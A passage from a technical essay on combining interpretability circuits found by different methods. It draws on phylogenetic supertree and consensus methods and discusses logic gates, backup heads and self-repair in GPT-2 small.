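The distance measure penalises such circuits, but it evaluates a different selection of edges from the performance score. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues explain this in another *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper, on edge selection. The benchmark ranks edges by their signed scores when it measures performance, which puts edges that work against the answer last, but it ranks them by absolute value when it measures distance, so the same edges can come first. A combined set of scores can therefore produce one circuit that performs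 well and another that resembles the model.

Both measures test the circuit alone, so neither shows how much the intact model depends on it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore add two measures. The first is the performance lost when they alter the circuit, and the second subtracts the average damage to other tasks from that loss. The subtraction lowers the score of circuits made of components that every task needs.

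Known circuits would test this more directly, but Arad and colleagues' table has no InterpBench result for any of the ensembles, so the benchmark results don't show whether averaging recovers more true edges. Earlier results give reason to doubt that it does, since the version of EAP-IG with the best average faithfulness was worse than plain EAP at ranking true edges above false ones.

### Choosing between an intersection and a weighted vote

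The choice depends on what each kind of error costs. If including a false edge costs F and missing a true one costs M, the researcher should keep an edge when its probability of being real is above

F / (F + M)

With equal costs, the threshold is one half. If a false edge costs nine times as much as a missed one, it is 0.9.

In the calculation with three independent methods, about 287 true edges and 9 false ones get exactly two votes. An intersection rejects them all, which makes sense only if including a false edge is over 30 times as bad as missing a true one. Another 123 true edges and 936 false ones get one vote. Accepting them all makes sense only if missing a true edge is at least 7.6 times as bad as including a false one. Between these two ratios, majority rule is best. But if an edge's two votes come from copies of one method, it has a 30 percent chance of being real, and rejecting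 it makes sense even if the two errors are equally bad.

An intersection suits detailed manual study, where researchers waste time on each false edge. A weighted vote with a low threshold is better for deleting everything outside the circuit to get a smaller working model, because a missed edge could break the behaviour, while a false one only makes the model slightly larger. The same kind of vote also suits removing a harmful behaviour, since one missed route could leave the behaviour intact.

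Weighted votes need more justification, because the researcher can change the result by adjusting the weights. The researcher should fix the weights and the threshold before looking at the combined circuit, and also report the result with equal weights. If an edge passes the threshold under only one set of weights, the claim about it depends on the argument for those weights.

Votes can also be used only for cases with enough agreement, with the rest decided another way. *CauTion* (2026), which combines algorithms for inferring cause and effect, accepts every decision on which the algorithms are unanimous and sends the rest to a language model. Tench and Demeester accept edges with a majority and ask an expert about those with less support, up to a fixed number of questions. For circuits, a patching experiment could replace the expert.

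In the worked example, all five runs agree on B1-C and B2-C, which leaves five disputed edges. If each disputed edge were patched in both directions, noising would show an effect for A1-B1 and A2-B1, denoising would show one for A3-B2 and A4-B2, and neither would show one for A5-C. These ten experiments would recover the true circuit without weighting the votes. But this approach never tests an edge that every run omits, so it can't recover one that all the methods miss.

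## Supertree methods for circuits drawn on different parts

Voting rules usually treat an edge's absence from a circuit as a vote against that edge. This fails when the circuits consist of different parts. If one circuit contains attention heads, another MLP neurons and a third learned features, most parts are missing from most circuits because the methods used to find those circuits never examined them.

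Biologists have the same difficulty when one evolutionary tree covers wolves, bears and seals and another covers bears, seals, cats and whales. A supertree combines such trees into one that covers all the species. *The (Super)Tree of Life* (Bininda-Emonds, Gittleman and Steel, 2002) requires each source tree to share at least two species with the rest, and uses "consensus" only when the source trees all cover the same species.

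### How BUILD joins two trees

*Inferring a tree from lowest common ancestors* (Aho, Sagiv and colleagues, 1981) introduced the algorithm now called BUILD and applied it to a problem in database theory. Given several rooted trees, BUILD either returns one tree that contains them all or reports that none exists.

Bininda-Emonds and colleagues illustrate the BUILD algorithm with two small trees. The first covers species A, B, C and D and has the clades AB and ABC. The second covers A, D, E and F and has the clades AE and AEF. BUILD starts with all six species and links two of them if some tree has a clade that contains both but leaves out another species still under consideration. Species connected by links, directly or through others, form a group, and BUILD repeats the procedure inside each group.

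| Species considered | Links from tree 1 | Links from tree 2 | Resulting groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E, F | A-B, A-C, B-C | A-E, A-F, E-F | ABCEF and D |
| A, B, C, E, F | A-B | A-E | ABE, C and F |
| A, B, E | none | none | A, B and E |

Tree 1 no longer links A to C in the second row, because its clade ABC leaves out only D, which the first step already separated. The resulting tree has the clades ABCEF and ABE. Deleting E and F from it gives tree 1, and deleting B and C gives tree 2.

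BUILD detects a conflict when it reaches a group it can't divide. Suppose a third tree covers only A, B and C and pairs B with C. When BUILD reaches the group ABC, tree 1 links A to B and tree 3 links B to C. All three species are connected, so the algorithm stops and reports that the trees are incompatible. A later variant, MinCutSupertree, continues by cutting the links with the least support.

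*Speeding up iterative applications of the BUILD supertree algorithm* (Redelings and Holder, 2024) describes another way to handle conflicts. The Open Tree of Life project, which combines hundreds of published trees, ranks them and adds their groupings one at a time, using BUILD to reject any grouping that conflicts with those already accepted. The project aims to summarise the published trees, not to produce a more accurate tree.

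Even when the source trees do not conflict, BUILD can return clades that neither tree supports. Here it returns ABE, although neither source tree contains both B and E. Species E could also attach elsewhere within ABCEF without contradicting either tree.

### Matrix representation with parsimony

The most common supertree method instead converts the trees into a table. Ragan's *Phylogenetic inference based on matrix representation of trees* and Baum's *Combining trees to combining data* both proposed it in 1992. Baum presents it as a third option besides pooling the data and taking a consensus.

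Each clade of each source tree becomes a column. A species scores 1 if it belongs to the clade, 0 if it is in the tree but outside the clade, and "?" if the tree doesn't include it. The same two trees give this table:

| Species | AB (tree 1) | ABC (tree 1) | AE (tree 2) | AEF (tree 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | ? | ? |
| C | 0 | 1 | ? | ? |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | ? | ? | 1 | 1 |
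| F | ? | ? | 0 | 1 |

The researcher adds an imaginary species with 0 in every column to mark the root, then searches for the tree that needs the fewest changes between 0 and 1. A question mark can take either value, so it never adds a change. BUILD's tree needs four changes, one per column, which is the minimum, but many other trees also need only four. The only clade that all these trees share is ABCEF, so their strict consensus keeps it and drops ABE.

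Larger source trees have more influence because their extra clades add more columns. A fully resolved tree of 50 species contributes 48 columns, while one of five species contributes three. The method may also favour lopsided trees. Bininda-Emonds and colleagues report that attempts to correct the size bias failed, but that both biases seem small in practice. In simulations, the method recovered the true tree about as well as pooling the data did.

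Supertrees can also count the same data more than once. Critics pointed out that one supertree of mammals included five source trees that all used the same immunological measurements for bats. Counting duplicate runs as separate votes creates the same problem.

### What no supertree method can do

*Simple but Fundamental Limitations on Supertree and Consensus Tree Methods* (Steel, Dress and Böcker, 2000) showed that no method can always keep every relationship that at least one source tree contains and none contradicts, though this seems a reasonable requirement. Take four trees of the same five species, each with a single clade. The clade is species 1 and 2 in the first tree, 2 and 3 in the second, 3 and 4 in the third, and 4 and 5 in the fourth. The first tree puts 1 and 2 closer to each other than to 5, and the second puts 2 and 3 closer to each other than to 5. The third puts 3 and 4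 closer to each other than to 1, and the fourth puts 4 and 5 closer to each other than to 1. None of the trees contradicts any of these four relationships, but BUILD shows at once that no tree can satisfy them all, because they link the five species in a chain.

Their other result concerns unrooted trees, which show how species group together but not where the common ancestor lies. No method that returns a single tree can meet all three of these conditions: ignore the order of the source trees, treat all species names alike, and return a tree containing all the sources whenever one exists. Böcker (2004), in *Unrooted Supertrees*, proves this with three trees of four species each. The first separates 1 and 2 from 4 and 5, the second separates 3 and 4 from 6 and 1, and the third separates 5 and 6 from 2 and 3. Exactly two larger trees contain all three. Swapping the names 2 and 6, and also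 3 and 5, leaves the set of source trees unchanged but turns each larger tree into the other. A method that ignores the order of the sources and treats all names alike therefore has no basis for choosing between them.

The number of solutions can grow quickly. Böcker constructs 40 four-species trees, covering 43 species in total, that fit into 1,024 different supertrees. Every supertree is fully resolved, but only one grouping appears in all of them. A program that returned just one supertree would make the result look more certain than it is.

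Circuits escape the first limit, because edges never exclude one another. BUILD would therefore never find a conflict between plain edge lists.

The symmetry argument carries over. In the worked example, ACDC finds A4-B2 and Edge Pruning finds A3-B2, while every other run finds both edges or neither. Swapping the names A3 and A4 therefore leaves the same collection of circuits, so any rule that treats all runs the same way and all components the same way must keep both edges or neither. If a rule returns just one, as the integer program that restores connections does, the choice is arbitrary.

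### Majority rule when trees cover different species

Some biologists doubted that majority rule could work for supertrees, because a tree that lacks some of a clade's species neither contains the clade nor clearly contradicts it. Cotton and Wilkinson (2007), in *Majority-Rule Supertrees*, look for the tree with the smallest total difference from the source trees rather than counting clades directly. When the source trees all cover the same species, the majority tree has this property. They extend the measure of difference to trees that cover different species.

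Support for a clade in a supertree can be measured in two ways when some source trees lack some species. Pruning removes from the supertree any species that a source tree lacks, then compares the two. Grafting adds the missing species to each source tree, in the positions that make the trees agree best. In one example, two of four source trees support the clade ABCD, one contradicts it, and one lacks a species needed to judge. Pruning leaves out the last tree and gives 2/3, or 66 percent. Grafting counts it as support because it is compatible with the clade, and gives 3/4, or 75 percent.

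Cotton and Wilkinson recommend reporting a clade's support as a share of only the trees that could have supported it, along with a measure of the absolute amount of support. The smaller denominator is the useful idea for circuits.

Grafting doesn't suit circuits. If a run couldn't test an edge, nothing in its circuit contradicts that edge, so grafting would count the run as support for it. If one run found an edge and four others couldn't test it, the edge would have 100 percent support from five runs.

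### Coding edges as found, not found or unknown

The adaptation to circuits is new and untested. An edge gets a 1 from each run that found it, a 0 from each run that could have found it but didn't, and a "?" from each run that could not have found it even if it is real. The runs that give a 1 or 0 are the informative runs for that edge, and its support is the fraction of them that give a 1. The researcher can decide on each edge separately, so no parsimony search is necessary.

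In the worked example, the denoising run scores "?" for both edges into B1, which needs both of its inputs. Both noising runs of EAP score "?" for the edges into B2, which needs only one. ACDC and Edge Pruning each score "?" for the edge into B2 that they discarded as redundant.

| Run | A1-B1 | A2-B1 | A3-B2 | A4-B2 | B1-C | B2-C | A5-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, noising | 1 | 1 | ? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
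| EAP, noising, logit difference | 1 | 1 | ? | ? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| EAP, noising, probability difference | 1 | 1 | ? | ? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge Pruning, noising | 1 | 1 | 1 | ? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| EAP, denoising | ? | ? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Support** | **4/4** | **4/4** | **2/2** | **2/2** | **5/5** | **5/5** | **2/5** |

Every true edge has full support and the false edge has 40 percent, so majority rule now recovers the true circuit exactly.

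### Testing the coding

This success is partly circular, because the researcher could fill in the question marks only by knowing which inputs B1 and B2 need, which amounts to knowing most of the circuit already.

A mechanical rule requires less knowledge. The researcher could decide in advance that when a method finds an edge in only one direction of patching, its omission in the other direction counts as unknown. In the example, only EAP ran in both directions. The edges into B1 still score 4/4. Those into B2 drop to 2/3, because ACDC and Edge Pruning now each count as a 0 for the edge they discarded. The false edge rises to 2/4, because EAP found it only by noising and the denoising run no longer counts against it. A threshold of more than half still recovers the true circuit, but only narrowly, since the false edge is exactly at half. Merging the two duplicate runs widens the gap by lowering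 the false edge to 1/3 while the edges into B2 stay at 2/3.

The rule raised support for the false edge as well as the true ones, because an edge that appears in only one direction may be an error or part of a gate. Any reason for coding an omission as unknown must therefore apply to every edge of the same kind, whether or not the researcher expects the edge to be real. Otherwise the researcher could code all three omissions of A5-C as unknown and raise its support to 2/2.

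A false edge that only one method could report is harder to guard against, because it scores 1/1. The earlier calculation with three independent methods shows how weak such a score is. Under the same assumptions, and if unknowns carry no weight, the probability that an edge is real depends on the score as follows:

| Score | Probability that the edge is real |
|---|---|
| 1/1 | 59% |
| 2/2 | 99% |
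| 1/3 | 12% |

Coding two genuine omissions as unknown would turn 1/3 into 1/1 and raise the apparent probability from 12 to 59 percent. Each question mark therefore needs a stated reason, such as one of these:

- The method's graph does not contain the edge.
- The normal and altered inputs are identical at the relevant position.
- The method holds fixed the quantity through which the edge acts.
- A separate experiment has shown that the edge belongs to a gate that the method can't detect.

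The researcher should also set a minimum number of informative runs for each edge, counting duplicate runs once. The causal-graph threshold that rises when there are few voters would do this automatically. With both of its settings at 0.5, an edge with one informative run would need 127 percent support, which is impossible. An edge with two would need 79 percent, so both runs would have to find it. An edge with too few informative runs is unresolved, not rejected.

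Reporting the range of possible support also helps, because it shows how much depends on the unknowns. Counting every "?" as a 0 gives the lowest possible support, and counting each as a 1 gives the highest. The range is 40 to 100 percent for A3-B2 and 80 to 100 percent for A1-B1, while support for the false edge is exactly 40 percent either way. The claim about A3-B2 therefore depends heavily on the reasons for its three question marks.

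### What feature circuits cannot include

The reason for an unknown in a feature circuit is often clear. An attribution graph is a diagram of how features affect one another and the output on one prompt. To compute one, researchers usually replace the MLP blocks with transcoders and hold the attention patterns fixed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the explanation then leaves out how attention chooses where to look. An edge that acts through a head's query or key input should therefore score "?" in such a run. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also holds attention patterns fixed, in models that process images as well as text.

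Transcoders don't reproduce the MLP blocks perfectly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds an error term for the difference, so no feature represents any part of the mechanism that falls in that term. To save memory, the paper also computes connections from only the 7,500 most influential features. Connections from the remaining features are untested, although those features' low ranking is some evidence that they matter little.

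### Mapping neurons and features to larger parts

Supertrees have a similar problem when one source tree lists the grey wolf, another the genus *Canis* and a third mammals. Most methods would treat these as three separate species. In *Amalgamating Source Trees with Different Taxonomic Levels*, Berry, Bininda-Emonds and Semple (2013) consider it acceptable to replace a species with the larger group it belongs to. Replacing a group with species adds assumptions, because the researcher must either include every member or choose one to represent the group.

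For circuits, mapping upwards means replacing a neuron or transcoder feature with the MLP block it belongs to. A sparse autoencoder feature from the residual stream can be mapped only to a layer, because the stream at that point combines the outputs of many earlier components. Mapping downwards would involve the same guesswork as converting a circuit to a finer graph.

Even mapping upwards can destroy most of the information if a block counts as found whenever the circuit contains one of its neurons. If we chose 2,200 MLP neurons at random from Gemma 2 2B, the size of a typical neuron circuit in that model, we would select about 85 from each of its 26 MLP blocks and almost certainly miss none of the blocks. Two such random circuits would have a Jaccard index of about 0.005 before mapping and 1 afterwards. A block should therefore count as found only if altering its selected neurons together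 has a clear effect.

Edges between features are harder to map onto heads, because many heads may carry a single edge. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares GPT-2 with a version trained to use fewer attention connections. In one comparison, the paths between features involved more than forty heads in the ordinary model and five in the sparse one. So mapping one feature edge onto heads could add dozens of edges to the vote.

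Berry and colleagues' own solution keeps both levels. Their MultiLevelSupertree algorithm accepts trees in which an ancestor carries the name of a larger group, and preserves the fact that one name belongs inside another. The equivalent for circuits is to keep separate entries for a block and its neurons. The following coding is a proposal:

| Result of the run | Block | Neurons in the block |
|---|---|---|
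| Tested the block and found it | 1 | ? |
| Tested the block and did not find it | 0 | ? |
| Found neurons with a clear joint effect | 1 | 1 if found, otherwise 0 |
| Tested the neurons and found none | ? | 0 |

The second and fourth rows have question marks because the levels can disagree in two ways. If one neuron adds 0.5 to the output and another subtracts 0.5, the block has no overall effect, even though both neurons matter. If 1,000 neurons each add 0.001, none passes a cut-off of 0.01, but together they add 1.

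### Comparing circuits across levels

Li and Subramani compared circuits of sparse autoencoder features, of neurons, and of heads and blocks in Gemma 2 2B. Feature circuits were slightly more consistent across examples than neuron circuits, but far less consistent than circuits of heads and blocks. Removing a task's own feature circuit lowered accuracy more than removing another task's, by 28.3 percent of the original accuracy. The difference was 29.7 percent for neuron circuits, and there was none for circuits of heads and blocks. Mapping features up to blocks would therefore probably discard what distinguishes one task from another.

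Similar behaviour doesn't show that the circuits contain matching parts. To look for matches, a researcher could check whether the selected features come from the same blocks as the selected neurons, and compare the result with random selections.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are individual neurons "in disguise". Retraining a transcoder from a different random start can produce different features, but the paper finds that this instability is concentrated among features that don't match a neuron. A researcher could treat a matching feature and neuron as one unit, and map the other features only to their block.

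Circuits at different levels aren't comparable just because they have the same number of parts, so it makes more sense to match them by faithfulness than by size, and to report both faithfulness and size. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, about 100 features explain most of Pythia-70M's behaviour on subject-verb agreement, while it takes about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. But Li and Subramani cite newer work that finds neuron circuits to be as sparse as feature circuits, so the gap may depend on how researchers score the neurons.

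### When circuits share too little to be joined

Böcker considers it unreasonable to build a supertree from two trees with no species in common. Limited overlap can also leave a supertree with few groups. When Cotton and Wilkinson combined five gene trees for fruit flies, both versions of their method kept only one group of three species and the arrangement within it. They attribute this partly to conflict and partly to a lack of useful overlap.

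For circuits, the relevant overlap is between the edges each run could test, not the edges it found. Suppose one method examines only attention heads in GPT-2 small and another only MLP blocks, and both include the input and the output. The first can test 29,089 edges and the second 91. The only edge both can test is the direct connection from input to output. Neither can test the 3,312 edges between heads and MLP blocks.

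Combining these two circuits would involve almost no voting, since nearly every edge would score 1/1 or 0/1. The combined circuit also couldn't show whether a head in one circuit sends its signal to a block in the other. Drawing that connection would be like accepting the clade ABE, which fits both source trees but is supported by neither. The researcher can present the circuits side by side, or add runs that cover both kinds of component and test the edges between them.

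## Mechanisms that only one method finds

An edge that only one method reports may be an error, or it may belong to a real mechanism that the other methods can't detect. Vote counts don't distinguish these cases. If the worked example had no denoising run, each true edge into B2 would have one vote, and so would the false edge A5-C once the duplicate runs were merged. To tell such edges apart, a researcher needs to know what each method can miss.

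### Gates that one direction of patching can't detect

Chen and colleagues describe circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. An AND gate is active only if all its inputs are, an OR gate is active if at least one is, and an additive gate sums its inputs. In the worked example, B1 is an AND gate, B2 is an OR gate and C is additive.

Their toy model has two attention heads that feed one gate. Each head sends a 1 when it is active and a 0 when it is ablated. If x is the sum of the two inputs, the first two gates are

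AND: ReLU(x − 1)

OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The additive gate outputs x itself. The slopes in the table show how strongly each gate responds to a small change in one input.

| Gate | Output, no inputs active | Output, one active | Output, both active | Slope, none active | Slope, both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
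| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Additive | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Noising misses both inputs to an OR gate because the gate stays at 1 when only one input is switched off. Denoising misses both inputs to an AND gate because the gate stays at 0 when only one input is switched on.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical AND gate in language. To complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds only when both words are present. If the altered input consists of random words, denoising the head alone restores nothing, because "Peace" is still missing.

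EAP misses the same gates because it relies on the slope at the starting point, which is zero for an OR gate under noising and for an AND gate under denoising. ACDC does slightly better because its removals are permanent. When it noises the first input to an OR gate, nothing changes, so it removes that edge. The gate then depends entirely on the other input, which ACDC keeps. A learned mask also keeps one input, because matching the model's output requires one and the penalty on open edges removes the other.

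Chen and colleagues summarise what each type of method can recover. Here "complete" means that removing the circuit from the model stops the behaviour.

| Direction and method | AND inputs | OR inputs | Additive inputs | Faithful | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising, greedy search (ACDC) | all | some | all | yes | no |
| Noising, linear estimation (EAP) | all | none | all | no | no |
| Noising, learned mask (Edge Pruning) | all | some | all | yes | no |
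| Denoising, greedy search | some | all | all | no | yes |
| Denoising, linear estimation | none | all | all | no | no |
| Denoising, learned mask | some | all | all | no | yes |

The last two columns follow from the others. A circuit can be faithful with only one input to each OR gate, but it needs every input to each AND gate. Removing the circuit stops the behaviour only if it contains every input to each OR gate, but one input to each AND gate is enough.

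The table covers plain EAP, but the toy gates suggest that EAP-IG can detect both kinds of gate. If both inputs fall steadily from 1 to 0, each gate has a slope of 1 for half the way and 0 for the other half, so each input scores about 0.5. EAP-IG would therefore find all four edges, but its scores would not distinguish the two kinds of gate.

Chen and colleagues assume in this analysis that each gate connects directly to the output. When one gate feeds another, testing edges one at a time can miss a component with both noising and denoising. Suppose B is active if A1 or A2 is, and the output is active only if both B and A3 are. Noising A1 doesn't change the output, because A2 keeps B active. Denoising A1 activates B, but A3 is still inactive, so the output doesn't change either.

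### Inferring the gate from two circuits

Chen and colleagues compared noising and denoising circuits and used these gates to label the edges. They labeled an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and additive otherwise. *CLUE* (2025) later used these labels to locate the parts of a language model to edit when removing unwanted knowledge.

Chen and colleagues tested the labels on IOI in GPT-2 small by removing either one or two edges into the same node, and the results matched all three definitions. For AND edges, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. Removing a single OR edge did little damage, and removing two additive edges did much more damage than removing one.

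The rule has no label for an error, however. If noising reports a false edge and denoising does not, the edge counts as AND.

Matching the sizes of the two circuits prevents many other false labels. But when two circuits have the same number of edges, the number found only in the first always equals the number found only in the second, so the rule will label as many edges AND as OR, whatever the model contains. Chen and colleagues report nearly equal numbers of all three types for ACDC, and the matching may explain part of this balance.

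They also built combined circuits by adding each edge's noising and denoising effects. On IOI, Greater-Than and a grammar task, they compared these with ordinary noising circuits of the same size, from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing the combined circuit damaged the model more than removing the noising circuit, especially with EAP, which suggests that the noising circuits had left out alternative inputs. But with ACDC and Edge Pruning, the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful when run alone, so measuring only faithfulness would not have revealed the missing edges.

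The gates that ACDC found on IOI also suggest where to look for alternatives. Inputs to an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function, usually in nearby layers. Inputs to an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions. For example, one kind of head needs both a signal that a word has appeared before and a signal that identifies the preceding word.

### Backup heads and self-repair

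*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard philosophical example to distinguish two kinds of redundancy. In overdetermination, which corresponds to an OR gate, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken it, so preventing one throw changes nothing. In preemption, which corresponds to a backup head, Suzy's rock hits first, but Billy's would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown. An experimenter can find a backup by removing the main component first, but with overdetermination it isn't clear which components to remove together.

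Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Most components that share an effect each contribute part of it, so each can be detected on its own. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-2 small contains some real OR gates, but it is a small model, and additive gates contributed the most to its output.

The evidence for backups is stronger. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held those eight heads at their normal outputs to stop them compensating, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

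Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head if a method scores each head only in the intact model. They therefore measure how much a head's effect grows after the main components are gone:

growth = effect of removing the head without the main components − effect of removing it with them present

They ranked 141 heads by this growth, and the probability that a known backup outranked another head was 0.94, compared with 0.58 for EAP-IG and 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. The comparison favours their approach, because Wang and colleagues had also identified the backups by removing the name movers. Growth correlated positively with the amount of repair in eleven of twelve further tests, which included other mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

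Gong and colleagues' figures are compatible with Ahmad and colleagues' view that apparent backups are counterweights rather than dormant parts. The backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, and their response grew as the researchers removed more name movers. Whether a backup head is a counterweight or a dormant part, a researcher has to measure it with and without the main components.

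Part of the compensation may come from the final normalisation layer rather than from backups, because that layer rescales the remaining activations when a head is missing. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attributed some of the self-repair they observed to this rescaling. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts. Rescaling seems to be a minor factor in the newer studies. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed, the known backups kept about 80 percent of their growth. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the response they examined.

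### How much a lone finding is worth

In the earlier calculation with three equally able methods, an edge that only one of them reports has a 12 percent chance of being real. That chance rises to 30 percent if one of the other two methods cannot detect this kind of edge, and to 59 percent if neither can.

The researcher usually doesn't know whether the other two methods can detect the edge. The table shows how the probability changes with the share of true edges that neither method can detect, assuming both can detect the rest.

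| Share of true edges that the others can't detect | Probability that a lone finding is real |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12% |
| 10% | 21% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 100% | 59% |

These figures assume that the methods make independent errors. If the other two methods always agree, their omissions count as one, and the 12 percent becomes 30 percent even though neither is blind. Dependence can also make a lone finding look more reliable than it is. A method may be especially likely to report false edges of one kind, such as those where its gradient is misleading. If it reports 10 percent of false edges of that kind instead of 1 percent, the probability is about 12.5 percent instead of 59 percent, even when both other methods are blind.

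A known blind spot therefore makes an edge worth testing, but it isn't enough to establish that the edge is real.

### Testing a single-method edge

The following proposed procedure combines steps from several studies. The first step is to repeat the run on fresh prompts and with different random settings. An edge that rarely returns is probably noise, unless it may be an input to an OR gate. If ACDC visits edges in a random order, it will keep each input to a two-input OR gate about half the time. The researcher should therefore check whether another edge into the same node appears in the runs that lack the first one.

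Next, the researcher uses the other methods' raw scores to help judge whether those methods could have found the edge. If a method kept 400 edges and ranked this one 410th, it nearly kept the edge. If it ranked the edge 20,000th, either the edge is unimportant or the method cannot detect it. The reasons for coding an omission as unknown in a supertree table can help the researcher decide between these explanations. The researcher should also patch the edge in the other direction, although gates that feed other gates can hide an edge in both directions.

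The most informative step is to remove the edge together with a suspected substitute. The table shows how much damage noising would do in simple cases, where one working edge has an effect of 1.

| Relationship between the edges | Edge removed | Substitute removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent contributions | 1 | 1 | 2 |
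| Only the substitute matters | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the worked example, noising either A3-B2 or A4-B2 has no effect, but noising both lowers the output from 2 to 1. Adding A5-C to any of these experiments changes nothing.

The choice of measure can make independent edges look like partial substitutes. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 and two independent edges each contribute 1.5. The model then prefers the right name to the wrong one with a probability of 97 percent. Removing either edge lowers this to 88 percent, and removing both lowers it to 62 percent. The joint loss of 35 points is almost twice the sum of the separate losses, even though the edges' effects on the logit difference add up.

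The researcher can look for candidates first among the other edges into the same node. In GPT-2 small, any one edge has at most 156 of these, whereas the whole graph has about 528 million possible pairs of edges. Alternative routes may also meet at a later node, so the next candidates are heads with the same function in nearby layers, or heads with the most growth by Gong and colleagues' measure.

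A joint removal also needs a control, because removing more of the model usually does more damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. Removing the 16 best matches did not reveal the backups. The equivalent control here is to pair the edge with unrelated edges that are about as important as the suspected substitute.

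If there is no obvious candidate, the researcher can remove the whole known circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) tried this on circuits for the concept of animacy and found almost no working replacement in four models. The paper acknowledges that a backup might need a different objective, different data or many more edges. The removed circuit may also have included edges that every route needs, in which case removing it would have disabled any backup too.

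The edge should then be tested on prompts that weren't used to find it. Its effect should stay the same on prompts that keep the feature it supposedly responds to, and change on prompts that vary that feature. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses IOI prompts that mention Mary again before John gives her the drink, so that both names appear twice. If an edge helps the model by marking the repeated name, it should no longer favour Mary over John on these prompts. If it helps just as much as before, it probably does something else.

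The researcher can accept the edge if it recurs, if removing it alone or with a named substitute does more damage than the controls, and if the effect holds on new prompts. An edge that works only on one kind of prompt can be accepted for that kind. The researcher can reject an edge only if it fails to recur and there is no sign of an alternative replacing it, or if direct tests capable of detecting an effect find none. Any other edge is unresolved, including one that recurs in every run but has no effect in either direction and no known substitute.

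Testing many edges that only one method found requires a test with a low false pass rate. In the calculation with three equally able methods, 123 true edges and 936 false ones are each found by only one method. If a test passes 90 percent of the true edges and 5 percent of the false ones, it accepts about 111 true edges and 47 false ones, so about 30 percent of the accepted edges are wrong. Reducing the false pass rate to 1 percent lowers that share to about 8 percent.

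### What each rule loses

The table shows what happens to a real single-method edge under each combination rule if the researcher does no further tests.

| Rule | The single-method edge | What else goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection | Always lost | One blind method can also remove edges that all the others find |
| Majority rule | Lost, unless repeated runs of that method form a majority | If most runs use noising, alternative inputs tend to disappear |
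| Weighted vote | Kept only if the method has enough weight | The same weight admits that method's false edges |
| Union | Always kept | It becomes indistinguishable from every method's false edges |
| Supertree coding | Kept if the other methods' omissions count as unknown and one informative run is enough | A false edge that only one method could report also gets full support |

Supertree coding is the only one of these rules that distinguishes between an edge a method left out and an edge it could not detect. But its output is a plain list of edges, so even when it keeps both inputs to an OR gate, a reader can't tell whether the inputs are alternatives or the model needs both.

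### Consensus networks

Biologists can show alternative evolutionary trees together without choosing between them. *Using Consensus Networks to Visualize Contradictory Evidence for Species Phylogeny* (Holland, Huber and colleagues, 2004) uses unrooted trees, where each branch splits the species into two groups. A consensus network includes every split that appears in enough of the trees, even if some splits conflict. Where splits conflict, the network has a box instead of a single branch.

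The network combined trees for 106 genes from eight species of yeast and kept every split found in at least 10 trees. An earlier study had pooled the same genes and obtained a single tree with 100 percent statistical support for every internal branch. The network looked mostly like that tree, but it had boxes in two places where the genes disagreed about how some species were related, and pooling had hidden both disagreements.

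The same approach can compare methods. Holland, Delsuc and Moulton used consensus networks to show where two statistical methods gave different support for relationships among placental mammals.

The threshold limits how many mutually conflicting splits the network can show. No tree contains two conflicting splits, so if each split must appear in at least 10 of 106 trees, at most ten splits can all conflict with one another. *On the comparison of incompatibility of split systems* (2020) calls a set of splits k-compatible if it contains at most k splits that all conflict with one another. Majority rule gives k = 1, which is an ordinary tree.

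Low thresholds can make a network hard to read. In *Visualizing incompatibilities in phylogenetic trees using consensus outlines*, a network for only 17 species has 358 nodes and 843 edges at a threshold of 5 percent. The paper proposes a simplified outline with 106 of each.

For circuits, a lower threshold alone would only give a larger list, because edges never conflict. The researcher would also have to mark which edges are alternatives. Two edges may be alternatives if both are common but never appear in the same run, though nobody seems to have tested this. Suppose that in 20 ACDC runs with different search orders, A3-B2 appears in 9 and A4-B2 in the other 11. If the edges were unrelated, the chance of no overlap would be 1 in 167,960. If removing both edges together confirmed that they are alternatives, the diagram could show "A3 or A4" as the input to B2.

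The search for such pairs should cover only edges into the same node, because a set of 400 edges contains 79,800 pairs, and even a coincidence this rare could occur among that many.

### One consensus for each cluster

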